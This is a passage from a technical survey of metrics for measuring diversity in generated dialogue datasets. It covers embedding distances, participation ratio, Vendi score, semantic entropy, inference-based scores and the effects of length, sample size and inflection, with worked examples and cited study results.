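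#### Judging how a conversation unfolds

Tabarsi and colleagues did not check the judge's diversity ratings against human ones, and an independent experiment gives reason to doubt its trajectory ratings in particular. *A Similarity Measure for Comparing Conversational Dynamics* (Jung, Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2025) tested whether automatic measures recognise conversations that unfold similarly.

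They started with 50 online debates, some of which ended in personal attacks. For each debate, a model wrote one new conversation that unfolded like the original and another that unfolded like a debate with a different outcome. A measure was correct if it rated the first conversation as more similar to the original, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Measure | All on the same topic | Both new conversations on a different topic | Only the wrong match on the original topic |
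|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 52% | 50% | 2% |
| Language model with a simple prompt | 58% | 68% | 44% |
| ConDynS | 92% | 94% | 86% |

Embedding similarity was no better than guessing when the topic gave no clue, and almost always wrong when the topic was misleading. This supports Tabarsi and colleagues' view that a high embedding score is weak evidence about interaction patterns. But a language model with a simple prompt was only somewhat better. GPT-5 mini may have done better because it is newer and rated whole sets instead of pairs, but a human needs to check its trajectory scores.

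Jung and colleagues developed ConDynS to measure how similarly two conversations unfold. A language model summarises how each conversation unfolds without mentioning its topic, then turns the summary into an ordered list of patterns, such as a sarcastic reply followed by an apology. The model rates from 0 to 1 how well each pattern from one conversation matches the other conversation, with lower ratings for patterns that appear out of order. ConDynS averages these ratings, repeats the process in the other direction, and takes the mean of the two results. Averaging ConDynS over all pairs in a dialogue set would measure how varied the trajectories are, but each pair needs several model calls, and 200 dialogues make 19,900 pairs.

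### Human evidence on situations

Human review gives some support to the result for situations. Two of SafeTalkCoach's developers looked for communication mistakes in 20 dialogues from each generator, without knowing which generator wrote which. One mistake was the lack of a "teachable moment", meaning that no event led to the talk, the parent didn't suggest an activity, and the child didn't raise the subject. They found this in 95% of the dialogues from direct prompting and none from SafeTalkCoach.

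Almost none of the conversations produced by direct prompting had a specific cause, so their situations varied little, despite the set's high embedding score. The labels don't show how much SafeTalkCoach's situations differ from one another. In all three of its printed examples, the parent has heard or overheard something and then asks what the child thinks or knows about consent.

It is less clear whether SafeTalkCoach also varies strategies and trajectories more than direct prompting does, because the main evidence is a judge's ratings, which no human checked, of dialogues that differed greatly in length. Even this judge found no advantage for SafeTalkCoach over DiaSynth or FCS in either. FCS's variety has a drawback, however, since the two developers found that all 20 of its dialogues gave the child too much information at once.

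The evidence of low diversity is stronger for PSYDIAL. It had the lowest embedding score and never beat SafeTalkCoach overall, even though any bias the judge had towards longer dialogues would have helped it. The embedding score and the judge have different weaknesses, so their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

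## How length and sample size change embedding scores in German clinical interviews

The six sets of parent-teenager conversations differed greatly in length, which made their embedding scores hard to compare. Stolte and Fetzer measured the effect of length directly in German conversations about HIV and other sexually transmitted infections. In each one, a clinician fills in a medical history form by asking a patient about symptoms, partners and earlier tests.

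One language model filled in the form for an imaginary patient, and another wrote a matching dialogue. The plain set contains 51 dialogues made this way, averaging 846 words. For the 401 dialogues in the varied set, a program also sampled a conversation style, a patient profile, a setting and sometimes a dialect. It drew personas from a pool of five clinicians and eight patients, and a planner set the order of topics. These dialogues average 652 words, or 71 sentences.

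The researchers compared both sets with two English collections. MedDialog contains 603 real exchanges between doctors and patients, with about 8 sentences each. PriMock57 contains 57 consultations between real clinicians and trained role-players, averaging 1,507 words each.

They embedded every sentence with a multilingual E5 model and averaged the sentence embeddings, so each dialogue became a single point.

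### Distance and the participation ratio

The centre of a set is the average of all its points. The mean distance from the centre measures how far a typical dialogue is from that average, and the mean pairwise distance measures how far two dialogues typically are from each other. The mean squared pairwise distance is about twice the mean squared distance from the centre, so the two measures are closely related.

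Pairwise distance is also closely related to the embedding score from the previous section. Liu and Shu point out that the mean cosine similarity of embeddings with length 1 equals one minus half their mean squared distance.

Neither distance shows in how many ways the dialogues differ. If a set of interviews differed only in how nervous the patient was, the points might lie along a single line, however far apart they were. The participation ratio measures how many directions the points spread over. To calculate it, a program finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at a right angle to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. This is called principal component analysis. The variances along these directions are the eigenvalues, λ, and

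participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

For the eigenvalues 4, 4, 1 and 1, this gives 10²/(16 + 16 + 1 + 1) = 100/34, or about 2.9. The points vary in four directions, but two of them account for most of the variance. Four equal eigenvalues would give 4, and a single nonzero eigenvalue would give 1.

Moving every point ten times as far from the centre would make every eigenvalue a hundred times as large but leave the participation ratio at 2.9. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how far apart the dialogues are, and the distances don't measure how many directions they vary in.

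### Opposite rankings of the plain and varied sets

To compare the sets at equal size, Stolte and Fetzer drew 51 dialogues from the varied set 200 times and averaged the results.

| Score for 51 dialogues | Plain set | Varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.089 | 0.076 |
| Mean distance from the centre | 0.062 | 0.053 |
| Directions needed for 90% of the variance | 28 | 34 |
| Participation ratio | 9.2 | 23.3 |

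The plain set is slightly more varied by distance, but the varied set spreads over two and a half times as many directions, as measured by participation ratio.

Both results can be true. A set with eigenvalues 9 and 1 has more total variance than a set with eigenvalues 2, 2, 2 and 2 (10 compared with 8), but a lower participation ratio (1.2 compared with 4). The plain dialogues apparently differ a little more, but in fewer ways. Differing in more ways is probably better for training data, since a model needs examples of many kinds of variation.

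In the 200 draws, the varied set's participation ratio mostly stayed between 20.3 and 26.3, well above 9.2. The plain set has no such interval because it has only 51 dialogues to draw from. A few unusual dialogues could have lowered the plain set's ratio. Across both sets, the dialogue furthest from the centre had a distance of 0.150, compared with an average of 0.057. It is unclear which set this dialogue belongs to, but if it is one of the 51 plain dialogues, it would account for roughly a tenth of their variance.

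### Why longer dialogues lie closer together

Averaging sentence embeddings moves long dialogues towards the centre. Suppose the sentences in all dialogues come from one common pool. Each sentence embedding is the pool's average plus a deviation, e, and the deviations are independent with a mean squared length of σ². A dialogue of N sentences then differs from the pool's average by

(e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N)/N

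The products of different deviations average to zero, so the mean squared length of this sum is N·σ²/N², or σ²/N. The typical distance from the centre is therefore σ/√N, so a dialogue with four times as many sentences is typically half as far away.

Stolte and Fetzer tested this by embedding only 8 sentences from each dialogue in the varied set instead of an average of 71. The formula predicts that distances will grow by a factor of √(71/8), or 3.0. The mean distance from the centre rose from 0.053 to 0.151, a factor of 2.8.

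The close match counts against using distance as a diversity score. If one patient talks about symptoms throughout and another about test results, that difference should remain however many sentences are averaged. Adding a constant τ² for such differences makes the squared distance τ² + σ²/N. When this formula is fitted to the two measured distances, τ² is only about a tenth of the squared distance at 71 sentences. By this rough estimate, the distance between full-length dialogues mostly reflects variation among sentences that has not averaged out.

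The plain set's dialogues are about 30% longer, which should bring them roughly 12% closer to the centre, so length doesn't explain why the set has larger distances. At equal length, the gap in distance would probably be even wider.

Length also cannot explain the gap in participation ratio. The two sets differ by a factor of 2.5 despite fairly similar lengths, and cutting the varied dialogues to 8 sentences changed their participation ratio by a factor of only 1.4.

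#### The comparison with MedDialog

The effect on the participation ratio is still large enough to reverse a closer comparison:

| Dialogues compared | Varied set | MedDialog |
|---|---|---|
| 51 from each, full length | 23.3 | 24.3 |
| 401 from each, full length | 41.5 | 53.0 |
| 401 from each, German dialogues cut to 8 sentences | 59.3 | 53.0 |

The real exchanges appear more varied at full length, but the generated ones appear more varied when both sets have about 8 sentences per dialogue. Stolte and Fetzer conclude that they can't rank the two sets, and caution that the languages and medical topics also differ. PriMock57 has a lower participation ratio, 18.3 for 51 dialogues, but its consultations are more than twice as long as the varied set's, which would tend to lower the ratio.

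Two sets can spread equally widely around different centres, so even identical participation ratios would not mean that the generated dialogues cover the same situations as the real ones. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* proposes a measure that checks coverage. It first matches each generated text to the nearest reference text, even if many share the same one. It then requires the matches to cover all the reference texts in their proper proportions. The more this requirement increases the average distance between matched texts, the more of the reference collection the generated set has missed.

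#### Other embedding methods

Gao, Xu and colleagues (*Pooling and Semantic Shift*, 2026) prove that averaging embeddings with randomly chosen others from the same collection reduces the expected mean pairwise distance, and that averaging more of them reduces it further. They find that long texts have embeddings that lie close together mainly because the subject changes within each text, not because of length itself. Ten sentences about one symptom have similar embeddings, so their average stays close to each of them, while the average of ten sentences on different subjects is not very close to any of them. Clinical interviews that move from symptoms to partners to earlier tests are therefore likely to have embeddings that lie closer together.

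Embedding the whole text at once doesn't reliably prevent length from affecting similarity scores. Liu and Shu cut 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words to various lengths. As length increased from 10 to 150 words, the mean cosine similarity rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with the DeBERTa model and from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE, but stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with mpnet. The size of the correction for length therefore depends on the embedding model.

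One proposed check is a placebo test that needs no new embeddings. A program replaces each text with a random text of similar length from the pooled data and recalculates the score. Any difference that remains must come from length. An earlier analysis of Reddit comments had suggested that conservative users' comments became more alike after late 2022 and that liberal users' comments did so much less. The placebo reproduced 81% of that difference between the two groups.

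Their preferred correction is to group texts by length, calculate the mean similarity within each group and average the results. Both methods need texts of overlapping length, so they would suit the plain and varied sets but would not work for MedDialog and the German interviews. For those, the practical option is to cut the longer dialogues, although this discards most of each interview.

### The number of dialogues

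The mean pairwise distance doesn't systematically rise or fall as a random sample grows, but the participation ratio rises. A set of n points can vary around its centre in at most n − 1 directions, so 51 dialogues can't have a participation ratio above 50. The varied set's participation ratio was 23.3 for 51 dialogues and 41.5 for all 401. The number of directions needed to account for 90% of the variance rose from 34 to 139.

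Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive an approximate rule for this effect:

1/measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true

P is the number of items and Q is the number of features measured for each. The formula was designed for brain recordings, where researchers observe only some of the neurons. All the features of an embedding are observed, so the term with Q drops out here.

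For the varied set, the rule gives a true participation ratio of about 43 from the sample of 51 and about 46 from all 401, so the two estimates are much closer than the uncorrected values. The plain set's ratio rises from 9.2 to about 11. By this estimate, the varied set spreads over roughly four times as many directions as the plain set, compared with two and a half times before correction. Using sets of equal size makes the comparison fair, but small samples shrink the differences between them.

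The rule is only a guide because it assumes that there are many directions and that the points lie at similar distances from the centre. For MedDialog, it gives 46 from 51 dialogues and 61 from 401. Chun and colleagues provide a more accurate estimator, which removes the bias by leaving out products of an item with itself.

Adding dialogues that form a separate group can also lower a set's participation ratio, so the set can appear less diverse after gaining a new kind of conversation. When Stolte and Fetzer combined the varied set with the 51 plain dialogues, the participation ratio fell from 41.5 to 31.1. The difference between the two groups accounted for 9% of the total variance, almost all of it in one direction.

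### The Vendi score

The Vendi score is another way to count effective directions. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted it from ecology, where researchers estimate the effective number of species in a habitat. A program writes the similarities between all n texts into a table, divides every entry by n and calculates the table's eigenvalues, which add up to 1. The score is

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

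The score is 1 if all texts are identical and n if they are completely dissimilar. A score of 20 means that the set is as diverse as 20 texts with nothing in common.

For the previous section's set of 200 dialogues with only two different embeddings, the eigenvalues are both 0.5, so the Vendi score is 2. This low score shows that the set contains many copies, which the average did not show.

Friedman and Dieng found a similar conflict in sets of 2,500 generated molecules. One generator ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but last by Vendi score. Its output included clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules. The plain German set also has a high distance and few effective directions, though this alone doesn't prove that it contains near copies.

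#### How it relates to the participation ratio

The eigenvalues 4, 4, 1 and 1 become 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 when scaled to add up to 1. Their Vendi score is 3.3, and their participation ratio is 2.9. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2023) defines a family of scores that differ in how much weight they give to small eigenvalues. The original Vendi score has order 1, and the order 2 version is 1/Σλ², which is the participation ratio when the eigenvalues add up to 1. The lower the order, the more the score responds to rare kinds of text rather than common ones.

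The participation ratio in the German study measures variation around the centre, while a Vendi score based on cosine similarity usually also includes what all the texts share. This matters with E5, which gives almost any pair of texts a high similarity. If every pair among 51 dialogues had a similarity of 0.99, the Vendi score would be only 1.1, however many directions the small remaining differences covered.

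*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) subtracts the average embedding before calculating the participation ratio and an entropy-based score with the same formula as Vendi. The centred embeddings should not then be rescaled to length 1. Liu and Shu tried this rescaling on short stories from an experiment in which writers who received an idea from a language model produced more similar stories than those who worked alone. The result reversed with all three embedding models they used.

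Sample size also affects the Vendi score, which can't exceed the number of texts. According to *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024), samples below 10,000 are enough for the score to settle if the similarity uses a limited number of features, as cosine similarity between embeddings does. A set of 51 dialogues is far smaller, so Vendi scores for such sets are also comparable only at equal size.

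### Usefulness for training as a check

Researchers can check a diversity score by testing whether it predicts which set makes better training data. In the training test from the first section, Stolte and Fetzer found that the model Apertus 8B filled in 52.5% of the form's fields correctly before training on either set, 57.5% after training on the 51 plain dialogues, and 64.8% after training on 51 from the varied set. The version trained on varied dialogues did better than the version trained on plain ones on 22 of the 28 test dialogues.

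This result agrees with the participation ratio and contradicts the distances, but is weak evidence for preferring one score over the other. The 7.3-point difference has an interval of 4.5 to 10.4, which reflects only the choice of test dialogues. The researchers trained once on each set, so they don't know how much the results would vary between training runs.

The test also favoured the varied set. People acted out the 28 test dialogues, but the scripts came from the same generator as the varied set, with the same sampled styles and topic plans. The plain set was based on an older version of the form, so the model trained on it may have lost points because the fields had changed. A fairer test would use real consultations and a new plain set made with the current form.

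#### Tests with many training sets

Counting directions has a smaller advantage in larger studies. In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) built 53 training sets of 10,000 texts from instructions and chatbot conversations, trained a LLaMA model on each and compared the results with several diversity scores. They repeated the test on 25 sets with a Qwen model. Each correlation below is the average of two standard correlation coefficients.

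| Diversity score | Correlation with performance, LLaMA | Correlation with performance, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Total cosine distance | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Vendi score | 0.78 | 0.60 |

The Vendi score was only slightly better than cosine distance overall, but the two differed sharply on copied texts. Some sets repeated 100 different texts to fill 10,000 places. These sets produced much worse models than random selections from the full data, yet with the LLaMA model both had a cosine distance of 0.634. The Vendi score of the repeated sets was about 97% lower.

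The type-token ratio failed in this test, possibly because almost all the sets already had a wide vocabulary. It correlated negatively with performance for both models, so choosing training data by it would have been slightly worse than choosing at random.

The Vendi score can also be higher for a set whose variety is less useful for training. In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) generated two sets of mathematics problems. One used 10,000 example problems and 100 personas, so it had many kinds of reasoning but fewer topics and phrasings. The other used 100 example problems and 10,000 personas. In samples of 10,000 problems, the set with more personas had the higher Vendi score (24.5 versus 22.0), but the model trained on it scored much lower on unfamiliar tests (38.2 versus 54.8).

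Replacing the text embeddings with gradients, which describe how each example would change a small model's parameters during training, gave the correct ranking. The Vendi score calculated from the gradients was 63.2 for the set with varied reasoning and 51.9 for the set with many personas. These examples were mathematics problems, but personas are also a common way to vary dialogues. A new persona can raise an embedding score by changing a patient's job, mood and way of speaking, even if the clinician still asks the same questions and gets the same kinds of answers.

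## Whether the scores agree with human ratings of varied responses

In 2020, Tevet and Berant tested diversity scores in two ways that are more direct than looking at training results. Using sets of short responses to the same prompt, they varied the diversity in a known way and checked whether the scores changed with it. They also asked people how varied the sets were and compared those ratings with the scores.

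### A temperature test and a content test

In the temperature test, language models wrote sets of ten responses at 100 sampling temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2. The models had three tasks: ending a four-sentence story, replying to a Reddit comment, and continuing a three-word opening. If raising the temperature increases diversity, a good diversity score should rise with temperature.

People wrote the responses for the content test. Each writer gave five responses that differed as much as possible in content and structure, then picked one and rephrased it five times, which produced a second set with varied wording but the same content. Each task had 100 sets of each kind.

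Other people rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5, with ten ratings per set. Tevet and Berant then calculated how well each score and the average human rating correlated with the temperature or the kind of set. They didn't test self-BLEU. The closest score they tested was pairwise n-gram similarity, which compares the n-gram counts of each pair of responses. They reversed the similarity scores so higher values mean more variety.

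| Score | Temperature: stories | Temperature: replies | Temperature: openings | Content: stories | Content: replies | Content: openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Pairwise n-gram similarity | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

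The values in the two halves of the table are on different scales. The content test has only two kinds of set, so even a score that separated them perfectly would have a rank correlation of about 0.87, unless it gave some sets the same value. The human ratings for stories almost reach that limit.

N-gram scores did well on the temperature test because temperature mainly changes the wording. For a story about a fire next door, almost every ending at a temperature of 0.25 was "It was a fire." At 1.1, one ending was "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was," which has new n-grams but hardly any new ideas. In the content test, both kinds of set had varied wording, so both had n-gram scores close to the maximum.

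The sets in the content test still differed somewhat in wording, because people who change the content also change the words. Tevet and Berant therefore selected sets in which distinct-n had no correlation with content diversity. In a sample of 200 such sets of replies, the correlation with content diversity was 0.04 for pairwise n-gram similarity, 0.60 for embedding similarity and 0.70 for human ratings.

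The language and embedding models in these tests are long out of date, so the exact correlations are weak evidence about current ones. The weakness of n-gram scores depends less on the models tested, because it comes from counting words.

### Entropy over clusters of meaning

Two dialogue metrics from 2022 try to measure meaning instead. Han, Kim and Chang (2022), in *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation*, proposed Sem-Ent, short for semantic entropy. A program embeds the replies in a collection of training conversations and groups them into k clusters with similar embeddings. It then assigns each of a chatbot's replies to one of these clusters. If p_j is the share of replies in cluster j, the score is

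Sem-Ent = −Σ p_j ln p_j

A chatbot whose replies all fall into one cluster scores 0. If the replies are spread evenly over four clusters, the score is ln 4, or 1.39. The researchers used 20 clusters, which gives a maximum of ln 20, or 3.00. The Vendi score applies the same entropy formula to eigenvalues instead of cluster shares.

For their rating study, Han and colleagues combined two language models with four ways of choosing the next word, which made eight chatbots and 28 pairs of chatbots. For each pair, both chatbots replied to the same ten everyday conversations, and 25 raters compared the diversity of the two sets of replies. The researchers converted these comparisons into one rating, θ, per chatbot with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that chatbot i beats chatbot j is

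e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

Sem-Ent had a correlation of 0.81 with these ratings, compared with 0.35 for distinct-3. The entropy of 3-grams, which measures how evenly a chatbot uses different 3-grams, had a correlation of 0.70. Entropy for other n-gram lengths had correlations of only 0.39 to 0.52.

The study had 700 comparisons but only eight chatbots, so the correlations are imprecise. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.81 runs from about 0.25 to 0.96. Sem-Ent probably follows human ratings, but the data are too limited to show that it follows them more closely than the entropy of 3-grams does.

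Some clusters may reflect the length of a reply as well as its meaning. In Han and colleagues' examples, the two most common clusters contain very short replies such as "Thank you" and "Not yet", while the two rarest contain full sentences. If so, a chatbot could raise its score by varying the length of its replies.

Because Sem-Ent compares replies across conversations, it can detect a chatbot that gives the same few answers in every conversation, which the self-BLEU averages within excerpts could not.

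### Contradictions between replies

Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, measured diversity using natural language inference, the task of determining whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their program runs a model trained for this task on every pair of replies, in both directions. It adds 1 for each contradiction, subtracts 1 for each entailment and counts neutral results as 0.

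Suppose a customer complains that a parcel is late, and a chatbot generates three possible replies:

1. "i will send a new parcel today"
2. "i will send a new parcel"
3. "i will not send a new parcel"

| Comparison | Relation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | entailment | −1 |
| 2 to 1 | neutral, because the parcel might go out later | 0 |
| 1 to 3 and 3 to 1 | contradiction | +2 |
| 2 to 3 and 3 to 2 | contradiction | +2 |

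The total is 3, on a scale from −6 to 6 for three replies. Replies 2 and 3 differ only by the word "not", so they would count as near copies under an n-gram score, although the difference would matter a great deal to the customer.

The score can also miss variety. If the third reply were "which city do you live in", it would be neutral towards the other two, and the total would fall to −1. Replies that raise different subjects rarely contradict each other, so the score detects disagreement better than changes of topic.

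On Tevet and Berant's content test for replies, the basic score had a correlation of 0.59, the same as embedding similarity. A version that weights each result by the model's confidence reached 0.62, close to the 0.63 for human ratings. The 95% intervals of all four overlap, so none is clearly best. On the temperature test, the basic score had a correlation of 0.58, well below distinct-n's 0.89.

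Most of the useful information seems to come from the entailments, so finding replies that repeat each other may matter more than finding replies that disagree. In the content test, the number of entailments alone had a correlation of −0.65 with human ratings, as strong as the complete score's 0.63. The number of contradictions had a correlation of only 0.46.

### How the previous remark limits variety

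Some remarks leave little room for varied replies. In *Pragmatically Appropriate Diversity for Dialogue Evaluation* (2023), Stasaski and Hearst examined how the speech act (what a speaker does with a remark, such as asking, thanking or apologising) affects the next turn. They used 9,192 everyday conversations, each with five human-written versions of the next turn.

The inference-based score averaged 5.72 after questions, 5.20 after requests, 4.43 after statements of information and 4.29 after commitments to do something. Embedding diversity was 0.71 to 0.72 after all four. With finer categories, the inference-based score was highest after yes-no questions and lowest after thanks and farewells.

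The researchers also recruited 28 people with creative writing experience, who wrote five replies to each of several conversations. The average score was 7.3 after yes-no questions, 2.6 after thanks and 2.3 after apologies. Yes-no questions have a built-in advantage because "yes" and "no" contradict each other. But the writers also rated, independently of the score, how well each conversation would inspire different replies. They rated questions above thanks, and farewells lowest in their group. The writers disagreed, though, and one gave every conversation the highest rating.

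Stasaski and Hearst conclude that the diversity expected of replies should depend on the speech act they respond to. This matters for customer-service dialogues, where many conversations end with thanks and a goodbye. A set with many of these closing turns will look repetitive even if its agents handle problems in varied ways. Scoring the replies to each speech act separately would make comparisons fairer.

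### Confusing diversity with quality

Human ratings are an imperfect standard because people tend to give badly written sets low diversity ratings. Tevet and Berant noticed this in a pilot with graduate students. In the main study, they therefore asked raters to judge the quality of one response first, then ignore quality when rating diversity. Raters also had to write their own response, to make sure they had read the prompt.

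Raters find it hard to separate wording from content too. When Tevet and Berant asked specifically about the form of the replies in the content test, the ratings still correlated at 0.56 with the kind of set, although both kinds had varied wording. Asking raters about every pair of replies didn't help either. In the temperature test, pairwise ratings had a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.81 for ratings of whole sets, and cost three times as much.

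Automatic metrics can give high diversity scores to bad writing. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) tested 12 diversity metrics on sets of sentences that had to include certain words, such as "couple", "dog" and "park". Some sets contained paraphrases, and others contained nonsense or sentences with shuffled words. N-gram metrics were reliable for well-written sets but often gave high scores to nonsense. Embedding-based metrics were reliable for both.

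Their study also includes an example in which self-BLEU ranks two sets of sentences in the wrong order. They subtract self-BLEU from 1, so higher values mean more variety. Four sentences that all describe a couple walking with their dog scored 0.59, while a set with more varied situations scored 0.49. A Vendi score based on embeddings ranked the sets correctly, with 1.9 for the dog-walking set and 2.7 for the varied one.

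GPT-4o provided the reference ratings for this test. When the researchers asked it to choose the more varied of two sets, it picked the second set 87% of the time, even when they swapped the order at random. They then asked it to rate each set separately and averaged five ratings. The resulting choices agreed with those of five trained annotators 80.6% of the time.

That check covered only 70 pairs of well-written sets. For nonsense, the reference ratings came from a model instructed not to count nonsense as diversity, so the result partly reflects that instruction. That rule is sensible for dialogue sets, but it means the test measures useful variety instead of variety alone.

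Developers face the same problem when they train models to be more diverse, because a model rewarded only for diversity could earn the reward with malformed text. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, rewarded a model for varying the genre, style, tone and names in its stories, but only if a story met a minimum standard of quality.

### Human tests from 2025

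Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, tried to keep quality from affecting the human ratings. They showed people two GPT-4o responses to the same request and asked only whether the responses were meaningfully different. Eleven people judged each of 105 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority answer with several scores. They also told three language models what counts as a difference for each type of task, then had them judge the pairs. For creative writing, for example, the responses had to differ in their creative elements, not just their words.

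| Score | Correlation, all pairs | Correlation, creative writing | Correlation, advice and opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Compression | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Language models with task instructions | 0.90 to 0.94 | 0.67 to 0.87 | 1.00 |

The language models' scores matched human ratings best overall, but much of their advantage came from simpler tasks, such as naming a Spanish-speaking country. In creative writing, where people agreed with each other least, two of the three models correlated less with human ratings than embeddings did. Each type of task had only 15 pairs, so differences within one type are uncertain.

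N-gram scores sometimes agree with human ratings. In *Avoidance Decoding for Diverse Multi-Branch Story Generation* (2025), human ratings of story diversity correlated strongly with both BLEU and cosine similarity. The study compared different ways of sampling text, and in one comparison the average BLEU between stories ranged from about 1 to 33. When the wording varies that much, the content probably varies too, so an n-gram score can agree with human ratings without measuring content.

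A smaller test supports using language models as judges. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), people and a language model compared two sets of four responses for each of 18 prompts, with each set from a different generator. They agreed on most prompts about which set was more diverse. However, both usually chose the sets from one particular generator, so the test doesn't show whether the judge could detect smaller differences.

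### Counting distinct answers with a classifier

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts how many different answers a model gives instead of averaging the similarities between them. Its 1,100 prompts, such as requests for a riddle or a car recommendation, allow many good answers. Two answers count as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one.

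The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. To score ten answers, a program compares each new answer with a randomly chosen member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group that the classifier matches it to, or starts a new group if there is no match. The score, which the researchers call distinct-k, is the number of groups. It does not measure the share of distinct n-grams.

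This count is easier to interpret than an average cosine. GPT-4o gave 2.88 distinct answers out of ten on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. Eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts themselves, and their answers varied more than those of most models. Three leading models roughly reached the human level when they were shown their earlier answers and asked for a different one. These models are now old, but Klypa and Cherednichenko still used the benchmark in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026).

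The count depends on the classifier, which isn't very accurate. Its accuracy on the remaining 100 pairs is 79% in the main text but 71% in the appendix. If it got one pair in five wrong, with independent errors, ten equivalent answers would form about two groups on average, and ten different answers would form only five or six. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and one model averaged 6.74 groups, above that estimate, but errors still raise low counts and lower high ones. In the test by Jain and colleagues, the classifier's correlation with human judgments was 0.60, lower than that of embeddings.

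*NoveltyBench* also combines diversity with quality in a utility score. It assumes that a user asks for another answer with probability 0.8 each time, so later answers get less weight, and an answer that repeats an earlier one is worth nothing:

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) · Σ pⁱ⁻¹ · uᵢ

Here p is 0.8, k is the number of answers, and uᵢ is the quality of answer i, from 1 to 10, or 0 if the answer is a repeat. If three answers each have quality 8 but the second repeats the first, the utility is 5.4 instead of 8.

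Ranking the models by number of distinct answers would put the small model Llama 3.2 1B first, with 6.74 out of ten, even though its utility of 2.81 was lower than GPT-4o's 3.27.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) later adapted the classifier for solutions to mathematics problems, and this version reached 89% accuracy on 200 test examples. A version for dialogues would need its own labelled pairs and a rule for which differences matter. For example, a developer testing an assistant might count two refund conversations as different only if the agent's decisions differ.

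### From replies to whole dialogues

None of these studies asked people to rate sets of whole dialogues, so they don't show how people would judge them. The replies in a set share one prompt, and a rater can read them all in a few seconds. Even so, Tevet and Berant found that sets of more than ten responses became difficult to rate. Ten dialogues of 650 words, the average length in the varied German set, would take more than 20 minutes to read at a normal speed, and a rater would have to remember how each one unfolded.

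Ratings of replies also don't measure how a conversation develops. Embedding similarity tracked content fairly well in the tests with single replies, but it failed in Jung and colleagues' test of how debates unfold.

Researchers could adapt Tevet and Berant's content test to dialogues. Writers could produce some sets that vary only in wording, others in the customer's problem, and others in how the conversation develops and ends. Raters could then compare two or three dialogues at a time. This would show which kinds of variety people notice in whole conversations and which kinds change each score.

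## All four metrics on customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian

Diversity scores that count words are hard to compare across languages, because some languages express in one word what others express in several. The Finnish word "talossa" means "in the house", so Finnish needs one token where English needs three. The ending "-ssa" means "in", and Finnish has no word for "the".

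### How inflection changes word counts

Four phrases are enough to show the effect on type-token ratio (TTR):

| English | Finnish |
|---|---|
| the house | talo |
| in the house | talossa |
| from the house | talosta |
| into the house | taloon |

The English phrases have 5 types in 11 tokens, for a TTR of 0.45. The Finnish phrases have 4 types in 4 tokens, for a TTR of 1.00, although they mean the same thing.

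Lemmatization, which replaces each word with its dictionary form, removes the case endings but doesn't make the two lists comparable. The Finnish list becomes "talo" four times, with a TTR of 0.25, while the English TTR stays at 0.45 because "in", "from" and "into" are separate words. The English TTR drops to 0.25 only after stopwords, very common words such as "the" and "in", are also removed. A fair comparison needs both steps to work equally well in every language.

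Inflection also breaks n-gram matches. "My parcel is late" and "I am waiting for my parcel" share the 2-gram "my parcel". The Finnish versions, "pakettini on myöhässä" and "odotan pakettiani", share no token, because the verb for waiting requires its object in a different case. Inflection therefore raises TTR and MATTR and lowers self-BLEU, and all three changes look like greater variety. Embedding similarity doesn't count words, so inflection should affect it less, as long as the embedding model handles the language well.

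#### TTR as a measure of grammar

Linguists use this side effect to measure how much inflection a language has. *A Measure for Transparent Comparison of Linguistic Diversity in Multilingual NLP Data Sets* (2024) cites Kettunen (2014), *Can type-token ratio be used to show morphological complexity of languages?*, as evidence that TTR correlates with measures taken from grammars. *A Comparison Between Morphological Complexity Measures*, which covers more than 500 languages, reports strong correlations between scores calculated from texts and expert judgements.

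*Comparing morphological complexity of Spanish, Otomi and Nahuatl* (Gutierrez-Vasques and Mijangos, 2018) gives an example from texts with the same content in Spanish and Nahuatl, an indigenous language of Mexico that builds long words out of many parts. The Nahuatl side has fewer tokens than the Spanish side (81,850 compared with 118,364) but more types (21,207 compared with 13,233), so its TTR is 0.26 compared with 0.11 for Spanish. Text length can't explain this, because a shorter text would normally have fewer types.

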